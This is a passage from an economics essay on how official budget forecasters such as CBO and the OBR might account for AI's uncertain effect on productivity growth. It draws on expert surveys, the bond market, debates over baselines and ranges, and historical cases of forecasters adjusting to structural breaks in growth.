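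The median forecasts agree, but there is a lot of uncertainty behind them. Karger and colleagues split the variance of the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into its sources. About 84 per cent comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, 16 per cent from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy, and 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how able AI will become. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued in 2025 that the dispute was about the technology. However, the scenarios cover both robots and software, so two people who agreed on a scenario may have imagined different machines, and some disagreement about AI may have been counted as disagreement about its economic effects.

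Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, illustrate the pattern the survey found. They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they still call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has talked of 10 to 15 per cent.

The survey is least informative about this range. Karger and colleagues counted any growth above 10 per cent as 10 per cent when they pooled the answers, to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the result. The 90th percentile of the AI experts' pooled forecasts for rapid progress is at that cap. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical charts they were shown.

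Expert opinion is unstable as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews two large surveys, a year apart, on when machines would match people at every task. The median answer moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A budget office that had based its long-term projection on the first survey would have had to bring full automation forward by 48 years in the next edition.

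### Reading the bond market

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be worth more than survey answers. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and real interest rates rise until saving and borrowing balance:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

The parameter γ measures how fast an extra pound loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and everybody is sure that growth will be 5 percentage points faster, long-term real rates should rise by 5 percentage points. A rise that large would be obvious, so ordinary long-term rates would be good evidence that investors do not confidently expect transformative AI.

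They are much weaker evidence about a minority chance of it. Suppose that investors see a 20 per cent chance of growth 5 pp faster for the next thirty years, and an 80 per cent chance of no change. With γ at 1, the thirty-year real rate rises by

−ln(0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−0.05 × 30)) ÷ 30 ≈ 0.56 pp

If the possible boost were 15 pp instead of 5, the rise would be 0.73 pp instead of 0.56, and no boost could push it above 0.74. A bond pays the same in every future, and investors value it mainly for the futures in which they are not rich. Its price therefore contains some information about how likely a boom is and almost none about how big it would be. The rise would also be 0.56 pp if investors were certain that growth would be 0.56 pp faster, which is a very different forecast.

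A half-point change would also be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves interest rates. Dynan and colleagues note that CBO expects rates to rise by roughly as much as TFP growth does, but that AI could make them rise by more or less than that. Foreign investment in a booming American economy might hold rates down, while building data centres and power stations would push them up. Households might spend more because they expect higher incomes or because their shares have risen sharply, or they might save more because saving pays better. Government borrowing also affects rates, and CBO already projects a good deal of it. Even a clear rise in rates would be ambiguous, since people who feared a catastrophe would also have less reason to save.

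### Why an average of the four does not help

Combining the methods to cancel out their errors works best when the errors are independent, and here they are not. Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, Penn Wharton and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* all start from the same exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Many of the economists in the survey work on AI or growth and will know these papers. Averaging well-calibrated probability forecasts also produces a miscalibrated one, according to work cited by Karger and colleagues, who warn that their pooled distribution describes the range of opinion and was not built for accuracy.

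The bigger difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each model. A forecaster might mostly believe the task-based formula but give some weight to a model of explosive growth, in which AI has an even chance of adding 15 percentage points to annual growth.

| Weight on the explosive model | Chance of 15 pp extra growth | Contribution to mean growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.075 pp |
| 10% | 5% | 0.75 pp |

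CBO's whole adjustment for AI, 0.1 percentage points, lies between the two results. Forecasters would normally set such weights by checking which model had predicted better. They can't do that when the models give nearly identical predictions for decades, so the weight depends on how plausible they find each model's account.

Economists do not yet agree even on how much AI has already affected productivity. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, read a large upward revision to American data in March 2026 as a sign of gains from AI. The Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues attributed the same recent pickup in productivity mainly to older causes.

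### The case for naming a probability anyway

Many statisticians and decision theorists would object to this. In the tradition of Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a probability is a degree of belief, which people reveal by the bets they would accept or refuse. On this view, a finance minister who makes no preparation for 10 per cent growth is acting as though its probability were low, and leaving that probability unstated only makes it harder to criticise.

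Stated beliefs can also be scored. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives an event probability p scores (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not. Someone who gave the rapid scenario 14 per cent would score 0.74 if it occurred and 0.02 if it did not. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a number they do not believe. Superforecasters earned their title in tournaments that used this kind of scoring, and they tend to keep doing well for years. The survey by Karger and colleagues gives exact rules for deciding what happened, so its forecasts for 2030 can be scored in the same way.

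This is a strong argument for asking people for probabilities, and it answers the objection that the question is meaningless, but it does less to show that the answers are reliable. Tournament forecasters built their records on many questions that resolved fairly soon, whereas transformative AI is one question. If growth never takes off, a forecaster who gave it a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 0.5 per cent scores 0.000025. Both scores look excellent, although the forecasts differed tenfold. One would need about sixty comparable cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one event whose true probability is 5 per cent.

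An economist's forecasts can also contradict each other. Karger and colleagues checked whether each economist's forecasts for the separate scenarios were consistent with that economist's overall forecast. Depending on the question, 11 to 21 per cent were not, even after respondents had a chance to revise. Some of these failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted, but the respondents were paid experts who spent about a working day on the task.

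Dynan and colleagues declined to attach probabilities to their AI scenarios because they considered it "exceedingly difficult". When the Budget Lab at Yale put productivity forecasts from the survey into a simple fiscal model, its economists similarly did not offer the results as predictions, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

A budget office that put the chance of explosive growth at 5 per cent would have to explain to a legislature why it had not chosen 0.5 per cent, and it could point to no record of past forecasts that favoured one figure over the other. An investor who believes the 5 per cent figure can bet on it and bear the loss.

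## Should the baseline assume that AI has no effect?

Since nobody can give reliable odds on a large AI effect, a budget office could leave AI out of its baseline and extend past productivity growth until it has better evidence. CBO and the OBR have both assumed small positive effects instead, but there are reasons to assume zero besides doubt about the technology.

### The case for zero

A baseline that adds nothing to the past trend for AI does not assume that AI is useless. The trend already includes the gains from earlier inventions, so anyone who adds an amount for AI needs evidence that it will do more than replace those gains as they fade. Otherwise the forecast counts the same progress twice.

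A baseline of zero is also hard to manipulate. Anyone can check an average of past growth rates, but an allowance for AI is a judgement, and ministers can lobby for a bigger one. Under CBO's 2024 rule of thumb, raising the allowance from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points would cut projected deficits by about $600 billion over ten years without any vote on tax or spending. American politicians already look to growth to ease the debt. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, quoted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, roughly estimated that stabilising the debt would take real growth of 5 to 6 per cent.

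Recent data give the sceptics some support. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that CBO's forecast includes a gain that nobody has yet observed. According to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of his paper, growth in American output per hour rose from 1.3 per cent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 per cent since 2022. Luck attributes the rise to firms working through the surplus staff they had kept during the pandemic. Across industries, this labour hoarding helps explain the pickup, but none of six measures of AI use does. He warns that federal borrowing could be up to $2.2 trillion higher if the effect fades.

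The $2.2 trillion figure reflects much more than AI. Each 0.1 percentage points of growth corresponds to roughly $300 billion, so $2.2 trillion implies growth more than 0.7 points lower, seven times CBO's whole AI adjustment. Data up to 2026 also cannot refute a forecast of what AI will do by 2036. But the lack of visible gains so far is a reason to ask for a high standard of proof.

The last argument for zero is that wrongly expecting a windfall does more harm than failing to expect one. A government that budgets for a windfall and never receives it has to take back tax cuts or spending that people have come to rely on. If it leaves out a windfall that does arrive, it can spend the money later. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) gives an American example. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over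 ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to pass long-term tax cuts. The ten-year outlook soon swung to a deficit of $5 trillion, partly because of the tax cuts.

### Official forecasts tend to be too optimistic

Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments overestimated growth and budget balances, and the errors were larger at longer horizons.

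| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by | Budget balance too high by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 pp | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two | 1.1 pp | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three | 1.8 pp | 1.5% of GDP |

When growth fell 1 percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance also fell short, by about half a per cent of GDP. In Britain and the United States, three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3 per cent of GDP. That was roughly the size of the average deficit, so both governments were in effect predicting, year after year, that their deficits would disappear.

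Some of this bias was bad luck, since the data mostly cover 1999 to 2011 and include the worst recession in decades. But bad luck doesn't explain why the bias was larger in booms and in countries with more to gain from optimism. Euro members made more biased forecasts than other countries. Their budget rules cap deficits at 3 per cent of GDP, and their finance ministries could comply on paper by changing the forecast instead of the policy. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's work, found that most of them, even while over the limit, forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that their deficits would fall back below it.

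Chile was an exception. Reforms in 2000 shielded its forecasters from political pressure, and their forecasts of growth one year ahead were then too low by an average of 0.8 points. Frankel's remedy for optimism is therefore to change who makes the forecast, which doesn't require assuming that a new technology will have no effect.

Independent forecasters can be too optimistic, even though independence removes a motive for optimism. *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, published by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), reports that the OBR's successive forecasts proved too high and that over ten years it cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2 to 1¼ per cent. Adding nothing for new technology would not have prevented these errors, because the OBR wrongly expected productivity growth to recover towards its earlier trend. A baseline that assumes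 AI has no effect also relies on the past trend continuing.

### Zero is also a forecast

A baseline needs some path for productivity, so a forecaster can't avoid making an assumption about AI. Assuming no effect produces a path as precise as any other, and the budget office's own staff may not believe it.

Auerbach (2014), in *Fiscal Uncertainty and How to Deal with It*, describes a test of whether forecasters use all their information immediately. If they do, nobody can predict which way they will revise next. An office that privately expects AI to add 0.1 points but publishes zero until the evidence is firm fails the test, because its next revision will predictably be upwards. Auerbach found that successive budget forecasts by CBO and the White House between 1986 and 1999 tended to move in the same direction. He suggests that one reason may be that politicians prefer to receive bad news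 gradually. Releasing good news gradually is less tempting, but it makes a forecast inaccurate in the same way.

The assumption that AI has no effect also has to be consistent with the rest of the forecast. Baker (2026), in *The Democrats Are Back and the Deficit Hawks Are Singing*, argues that the present boom in data centres makes sense only if productivity growth rises enormously. He considers a scenario in which AI raises it from the 1.5 per cent a year in CBO's projections to 2.5 per cent, which would make output about 10 per cent higher after a decade. Baker is too quick to trust the builders, since investors have overbuilt before. But a forecaster who includes the construction boom in GDP and assumes that the finished data centres will have no effect on productivity should at least expect the boom to end.

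Assuming that AI has no effect may not be the cautious choice. It is cautious for the budget only if AI would improve the budget. In the model in the Washington Examiner article, raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent increases the 2035 federal deficit from 7.2 to 7.9 per cent of GDP, because interest and healthcare costs rise by more than tax revenue. Dynan and colleagues find that faster growth would reduce the debt if policy did not change, so the direction of the effect is in dispute. For a labour ministry deciding how much retraining to fund, assuming that AI changes nothing is not cautious at all.

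### What counts as central

Whether 0.1 points is too low depends on what the forecaster means by a central forecast. The following example uses a set of beliefs with invented probabilities.

| AI's addition to annual growth | Probability | Contribution to mean growth | Gain in output after ten years | Contribution to expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pp | 85% | 0.085 pp | 1.0% | 0.9% |
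| 1 pp | 12% | 0.12 pp | 10.5% | 1.3% |
| 5 pp | 3% | 0.15 pp | 62.9% | 1.9% |
| Total | 100% | 0.355 pp | | 4.0% |

The most likely outcome is 0.1 pp, which is also the median because the chance of a larger effect is only 15 per cent. The mean is about 0.36 pp. Expected output after ten years is 4 per cent higher, four times the gain in the most likely case. Nearly half of the expected gain comes from an outcome with a 3 per cent probability.

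Each of these figures is best by a different standard. The table below compares three numbers that the forecaster could publish.

| Published figure | Chance of being exactly right | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 pp | 85% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 0.355 pp | 0% | 0.43 | 0.75 |

The median gives the smallest average error, while the mean gives the smallest average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. A critic who calls 0.1 pp far too small and a forecaster who defends it could therefore agree on every probability in the example. Zero does worse than 0.1 pp on all three measures because every outcome in the example is above zero.

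The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) descriptions do not settle whether its estimates are means or the middle of the most likely outcomes. In 2007, CBO called its baseline the mean projection and also placed it in the middle of the most probable area, but both are true only if the outcomes are roughly symmetrical. *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025) commits CBO to the middle of the most likely outcomes, but some of the agency's methods produce means. For a bill on spills of hazardous materials, CBO expected about 80 incidents a year at an average cost of $230,000, while noting that most would cost less and a few would cost several times more. Its economic forecast also includes the average probability of a recession without predicting when one will occur.

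CBO can multiply the effect of a recession or a chemical spill by its probability because these events have happened often enough to count. An AI boom has no such record, and the mean is sensitive to the probability chosen. In the example, cutting the chance of the 5 pp outcome from 3 to 1 per cent lowers the mean to 0.26 pp, and raising it to 6 per cent lifts the mean to 0.50 pp. The median stays at 0.1 pp in both cases. To defend a median, a forecaster only has to judge whether the true effect is more likely to be above or below it, which is much easier than judging how likely an explosion is.

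In July 2026 Douglas Elmendorf told The Center Square, a news service, that he would use more than CBO's 0.1 points, although nobody can know the right number. This is consistent, because a person can think 0.1 is more likely to be too low than too high without having odds for every higher outcome. CBO may also be moving toward a higher estimate. Ma reported that Swagel said in October that CBO's forecasts due in early 2027 would incorporate its views on AI and that growth would be stronger.

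### Manski's case against single numbers

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, objects to publishing any of these figures alone. He calls the habit of reporting exact predictions from weak evidence "incredible certitude". *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives CBO's cost estimates as a leading example of a conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. In a 2010 letter, CBO told Congress that Barack Obama's healthcare reforms would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the reforms would change the behaviour of millions of patients, employers and insurers.

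Manski proposes that CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, perhaps the 10th and 90th percentiles of the outcomes it considers possible. If the budget rules need one number, a convention could set which point in the range to use. In a VoxEU article, he warned that trust in CBO's figures could break down suddenly if a disgruntled group in Congress exposed how fragile they were. He also pointed out that Britain already requires departments to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of new legislation.

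Experienced officials were doubtful. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased. Elmendorf, then CBO's director, replied for the agency in *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (2014). He said that Congress needs single values, that most of CBO's models don't produce ranges, and that when CBO does publish a range, people quote whichever end suits them. He did not think legislators were naive about the estimates. At the same event, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *The Long Run Outlook for the Federal Budget* (2014), he said members of Congress quite often believed CBO had the direction of an effect wrong, let alone the size.

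Congress's need for a number doesn't justify withholding the range, and CBO has sometimes given both. In 2014 it estimated that a minimum wage of $10.10 would reduce employment by 500,000 jobs, with a likely range from almost none to a million. A range for transformative AI would be harder to produce because CBO has no record comparable to the dozens of minimum wage studies it could draw on then.

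The illustrative beliefs above also show a weakness in Manski's proposal. Their 10th percentile is 0.1 pp and their 90th is 1 pp, so the published range would leave out the 5 pp outcome, which accounts for nearly half of the expected gain. Using the midpoint of that range as the single budget figure would mean assuming 0.55 pp, more than five times the median and well above the mean. Congress would still learn more from a range than from 0.1 pp alone, provided that the official figure remained the median and CBO described the larger possibilities separately.

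Forecasters can also go too far in avoiding single numbers. Robert Chote, then chair of the OBR, told an audience at the Brookings Institution that when Mervyn King, as governor of the Bank of England, would publish only fan charts, journalists enlarged them on photocopiers and measured where the middle was. Chote thought uncertainty was no excuse for forecasters to withhold their best judgement.

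### Caution belongs in the target

The unequal costs of error remain a good argument for caution, and a standard result shows how much caution they justify. Let o be the cost of each point by which a forecast is too high, and u the cost of each point by which it is too low. The assumption with the lowest expected cost is the one for which

probability that the outcome is lower = u ÷ (u + o)

If overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, this gives the median. If overestimates are three times as harmful, it gives the 25th percentile. In the example, the 25th percentile is still 0.1 pp, because no outcome is lower. Zero would then be the right planning assumption only if the chance that AI adds nothing were at least 25 per cent. Suppose the forecaster puts that chance at 30 per cent and lowers the chance of 0.1 pp to 55 per cent. The median is still 0.1 pp, but the cautious assumption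 is now zero.

The same beliefs thus lead to 0.1 pp as a forecast and zero as a basis for planning, and a government can use both. It can publish the 0.1 and aim to borrow less than its target allows, by the amount that the missing growth would cost. Auerbach recommends caution of this kind. He argues that governments facing uncertain budgets should save more than they otherwise would, as a form of self-insurance, and he treats this as a choice about policy. His proposal doesn't require forecasters to shade their numbers. (Whether uncertainty should also make a government act less forcefully is a separate question about policy.)

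If forecasters hide caution in the forecast, other users, such as a central bank judging how fast the economy can grow, receive a biased number without knowing it. If the people who forecast growth, tax revenue and spending each add a little prudence, nobody can tell how much prudence the total contains. Ministers who discover the padding will start to discount it. According to studies that Frankel reviews, Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Canada's budgets benefited, but legislators couldn't debate a safety margin the government had never announced.

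In Britain, the OBR publishes a median forecast, and the gap between that forecast and the fiscal target publicly shows how much margin ministers have chosen to keep as insurance. Chote called this a way to "smoke out" their preferences. The margin can also absorb shocks, as it did in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East cut it by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). Hall-Strutt (2026), in *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, a summary of the OBR's forecast, describes the remaining margin as small relative to the risks.

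The OBR estimates that productivity growth 0.5 points below forecast, which would leave output about 2.5 per cent lower after five years, would add about £40 billion to annual borrowing. The AI boost is worth about 0.6 per cent of output by then, so losing it alone would add roughly £10 billion (40 × 0.6 ÷ 2.5). A chancellor who doubts the OBR's judgement on AI could set aside that amount as an explicit reserve against an AI disappointment, while the OBR kept its forecast of the boost at 0.2 points. The reserve would be easy to divert to other spending, since every minister would know about it. But the chancellor would have to divert it publicly, and Parliament could see how much of the plan now depended on AI.

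## How did official forecasters handle earlier breaks in growth?

Official forecasters have a poor record of noticing changes in growth soon after they happen, which weakens the case for leaving AI out of the baseline until the evidence is firm. American productivity growth fell in the early 1970s and rose in the mid-1990s, and British productivity growth fell around the financial crisis of 2008. Economists call such lasting changes structural breaks. Official forecasts took about five years to catch up with each American break, and the British forecast took nine years to make most of the adjustment.

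### The slowdown of the 1970s

American output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year until the mid-1960s and by about 1.5 per cent in the 1970s. Economists usually date the slowdown to 1973. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) used the annual reports of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, to trace its estimates of trend growth at the time. The council's estimate was 2.8 per cent in 1970, and it lowered this to 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 per cent in 1977 and 1.5 per cent in 1979.

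Some economists outside government took even longer to recognise the slowdown. George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and academics did not agree that growth had slowed until towards the end of the decade. If someone in 1970 had planned for output per hour to grow by 2.8 per cent a year for ten years, and it had grown by 1.5 per cent a year instead, it would have ended up 12 per cent lower than planned.

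The delay is easier to forgive because productivity growth typically varies from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted in either American episode. A few bad years in the middle of an oil crisis could easily have occurred without a change in the trend.

### The speed-up of the 1990s

In the 1990s the data themselves were wrong. Economists now say productivity growth began to speed up in about 1995, but at the beginning of 1997 official statistics showed it slowing down. The last column below gives the growth rate for 1996 as statisticians measured it at each date.

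| January | CBO's trend estimate | Council's trend estimate | Growth in 1996, as then measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 per cent, the average of the previous 23 years and a sensible reading of the figures he had. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, was already setting interest rates on a hunch that the figures were too low. Robert Gordon, a well-known sceptic about computers, raised his estimate from 1.85 per cent in 1999 to 2.25 per cent in 2000 and 2.5 per cent in 2003.

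Part of the jump in 2000 came from a change in the national accounts, which began to count software as investment. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) report that revisions published as late as 2021 greatly changed estimates of productivity growth for 1999.

CBO's AI adjustment has a precedent in this period. Its January 2001 projection started from trend TFP growth of 1.1 per cent a year and added 0.2 percentage points for the improving quality of computers, twice what it now adds for AI. It added another 0.2 points for changes in how statisticians measured prices. A year later, after a recession, CBO cut its estimate of trend growth in output per hour by half a point. Output per hour then grew by more than 4 per cent in each of the next two years, among the fastest rates in decades.

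### The $5.6 trillion surplus

The same January 2001 projection showed federal budget surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion from 2002 to 2011. CBO expected that by 2006 the Treasury would be able to pay off all the debt it could redeem, according to *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, testimony by CBO's director at the time (Crippen 2002). The government instead ran deficits totaling $6.2 trillion over the decade (CBO 2011), which was $11.8 trillion worse than projected.

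The figures don't support the common account of this episode, in which forecasters believed in a new economy. CBO sorts the reasons for a changed projection into new legislation, changes in the economic outlook, and "technical" changes, which cover everything else, such as how much tax a given amount of income yields.

| Comparison with the January 2001 projection | Total change | Legislation | Economy | Technical |
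|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surpluses for 2002–11, as projected a year later | $4.0 trillion | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Actual budgets, 2001–06 | $3.7 trillion | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| Budgets for 2002–11, as estimated in 2011 | $11.8 trillion | 72% | 28% (with technical) | |

The middle row comes from *The Federal Budget* (Labonte 2006), a study for Congress. CBO had projected that growth would average 3.1 per cent from 2003 to 2005, and it averaged 3.2 per cent. Tax cuts and new spending, about a quarter of it military, would have produced deficits from 2003 to 2006 even if CBO had forecast everything else perfectly.

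The technical errors are the more useful warning for anyone forecasting AI. They came to more than $1 trillion over six years, mostly because CBO overestimated how much tax a given economy would yield. In early 2001 the Senate Budget Committee noted that higher estimates of capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, explained much of the technical improvement in the outlook. By January 2002 lower estimates of capital gains were a main reason for the technical deterioration. CBO's growth forecast was roughly right, but it misjudged how the stock market boom was affecting tax receipts. A forecaster today could likewise estimate AI's effect on productivity perfectly and still misjudge tax receipts.

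These shares are rough. CBO counts each law at the cost it estimated when Congress passed it, so the 2008 bank rescue appears as $189 billion of legislation, although CBO later put its cost at $19 billion. The financial crisis also dominates the end of the decade, and about 60 per cent of the revenue lost to economic and technical changes fell in the last three years, long after the argument about computers had ended.

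CBO had warned of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Uncertainty in Budget Projections* quotes CBO's advice to treat the outlook as "a fan of probabilities" rather than a single row of numbers. Congress passed the tax cut five months after CBO gave that advice.

### Britain after 2008

British output per hour grew by 2.2 per cent a year in the decade before the financial crisis and by 0.5 per cent in the decade after it, according to figures used by Thwaites and Christensen in 2025. This was a bigger fall than the American one of the 1970s, and the OBR took longer to accept it. The OBR repeatedly forecast that growth would rise from its current weak rate back towards the old one over five years. When the recovery did not come, it postponed it a little in the next forecast. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, described this as projecting a pickup "time and time again".

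The OBR trimmed its assumption for productivity growth in March 2016, when it accepted that some of the weakness might be permanent, and again that November because of Brexit. In March 2017 it still expected productivity growth to reach 1.8 per cent by 2021. Public Finance's *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK* (2017) compared that with an average of 0.2 per cent over the previous five years. In November 2017 the OBR gave more weight to the years since the financial crisis and made its largest cut. According to City AM's *Budget 2017* (2017), it lowered its forecast for trend productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, with growth reaching only 1.2 per cent in 2022.

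Even then, the OBR (2018) assumed in its long-term projections that productivity growth would recover after the five-year horizon, reaching 2.0 per cent a year from 2030-31 onwards.

The medium-term assumption then stayed at about 1¼ per cent until November 2025, when the OBR cut it to 1.0 per cent. Thwaites and Christensen calculated that a cut of 0.2 points would open a gap of £14 billion in 2029-30, equal to about 2p on the basic rate of income tax. They called a downgrade overdue. *Navigating in the fog*, from another think tank, IPPR, called it premature, because recent data were in line with the OBR's forecast and a cut would set off damaging tax rises or spending cuts. Only the first reason is a proper argument about a forecast, since the damage done by tax rises has no bearing on how fast productivity will grow.

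The September 2026 revision to hours worked came ten months after the downgrade. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026), output per hour grew twice as fast between 2007 and 2019 on the new figures as on the old. Van Reenen (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the revised growth since the crisis at about half the pre-crisis average, so there was still a slowdown, but a smaller one than the old figures showed. The OBR's old forecasts of hourly productivity now look less inaccurate.

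### Why models fail when the average moves

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry spent much of the 1990s working out which kinds of break ruin forecasts. They concluded that the main culprit is a shift in the long-run average to which a model expects the economy to return. A simple model shows why:

forecast of next year's growth = μ + ρ × (this year's growth − μ)

Here μ is the long-run average and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any departure from it that carries over into the next year. Suppose μ has been 2.2 per cent and ρ is one half, and the true average then falls to 0.5 per cent without the forecaster knowing.

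| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1.35% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.15% |
| Outcome, on average | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A year later growth is still 0.5 per cent, so the model forecasts the same rise again, starting one year further on. The OBR relied on judgement rather than this equation, but its belief that the weakness would fade had the same effect. A forecast h years ahead misses by (1 − ρʰ) times the shift, always in the same direction, and the error approaches the full shift as h grows. If ρ had changed but μ had not, the forecasts would have been too high about as often as too low.

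The quickest repair is an intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecasts. In the example, the model predicted 1.35 per cent and growth was 0.5 per cent, an error of −0.85 percentage points. Adding −0.85 to the equation every year gives the correct forecast of 0.5 per cent throughout.

The corrected forecast is right because the example has no noise. With noise, the correction treats a single bad year as permanent. If σ is the typical size of the yearly noise and ρ is zero, which is the simplest case, an uncorrected forecast has an average squared error of σ² + shift² and a corrected one has 2σ², so the correction helps only if the shift is larger than σ. With σ at 1.2 percentage points, roughly the variation in American productivity growth, the correction would have helped in Britain after 2008. For an AI effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points, it would make forecasts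 much worse.

### How long a shift takes to show

The same noise limits how soon anyone can see a break. The average of n years of growth has a standard error (its typical distance from the true trend) of 1.2 ÷ √n. A shift begins to stand out when it is twice that size, so

years needed ≈ (2 × 1.2 ÷ shift)²

| Lasting change in growth | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 5 pp | less than 1 |
| 2 pp | 1.4 |
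| 1 pp | 6 |
| 0.5 pp | 23 |
| 0.2 pp | 144 |
| 0.1 pp | 576 |

The council's total revision in the 1970s was 1.3 points. For a shift of that size, the formula gives a wait of 3.4 years, but the council took five or six. The formula understates the time needed because it assumes that the forecaster knows the old average and the date of the break. Even with that knowledge, a shift has only a 50 per cent chance of passing the test within the time given. Raising that chance to 84 per cent more than doubles the wait.

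It also assumes that errors in the data cancel out over time, but they may not. The recent revision to British data on hours worked changed average growth over 14 years by 0.6 percentage points. Ordinary noise in a 14-year average would be about half that (1.2 ÷ √14 ≈ 0.3).

For AI this means that no one will ever be able to tell from national statistics whether CBO's 0.1 points or the OBR's 0.2 was right. A forecaster who waits for so small an effect to show up in aggregate productivity before including it will never include it. A sudden jump of 5 points, by contrast, would be obvious almost at once, even to people who had thought it absurd. Suppose a forecaster gave such a jump a 1 per cent chance and growth then came in exactly 5 points above the old trend. If the noise follows a bell curve, that outcome is about 5,900 times more likely with the jump than without it (e^(5² ÷ (2 × 1.2²))),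 and the forecaster should raise the probability from 1 per cent to 98 per cent. A forecaster who started at 0.1 per cent should raise it to 85 per cent. In practice, a forecaster would wait another year, since the rebound from a deep recession can also produce unusually high growth.

So the disagreement over the odds of a growth explosion matters a lot for preparing for one, but fairly little for recognising it afterwards if it comes as a jump. Growth that builds up slowly, as in Jones and Tonetti's models, would be harder to tell from the old trend.

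A policy of waiting for proof works worst when the change in growth is moderate. Growth half a percentage point faster would take 23 years to show up in the data, but under CBO's rule of thumb it would cut ten-year deficits by about $1.5 trillion.

### Rules for catching up

Forecasters who can't prove that growth has changed can still give more weight to recent data, for example by averaging fewer years. The table below gives the typical error (the root mean square) of four estimates of the new trend, assuming that growth shifted five years ago and that yearly noise is again 1.2 points.

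| Estimate of the trend | Shift of 0.1 pp | 0.5 pp | 1 pp | 2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of last 25 years | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 1.62 |
| Average of last 10 years | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| Average of last 5 years | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Midpoint of the 25-year and 5-year averages | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

A 25-year average, like the one CBO starts from (though CBO weights the years), is the best choice if growth has changed little and the worst if it has changed a lot. The midpoint of a long and a short average is always close to the best choice for shifts of up to one percentage point, and it beats both averages for shifts of half a point and one point. This is one reason forecasters often find that combining mediocre forecasts works better than picking one.

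The OBR has in effect been combining averages too. Giving equal weight to the decades before and after the crisis yields about 1.35 per cent, close to its assumption until 2025. Thwaites and Christensen show that a weight of 70 per cent on the later decade yields 1.0 per cent, the assumption the OBR adopted next. But without its allowance for AI, the new figure is only 0.8 per cent, which implies a weight of about 82 per cent on the later decade. If growth after the crisis was about 1.0 per cent, as the revised data suggest, even a 70 per cent weight on that decade would give nearly 1.4 per cent without an allowance for AI.

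A Kalman filter makes the updating systematic. It assumes that the trend drifts a little every year and that noise hides it, and it revises the estimate by a fixed share of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

The share λ, called the gain, depends on φ, the variance of the yearly drift in the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

λ = (φ ÷ 2) × (√(1 + 4 ÷ φ) − 1)

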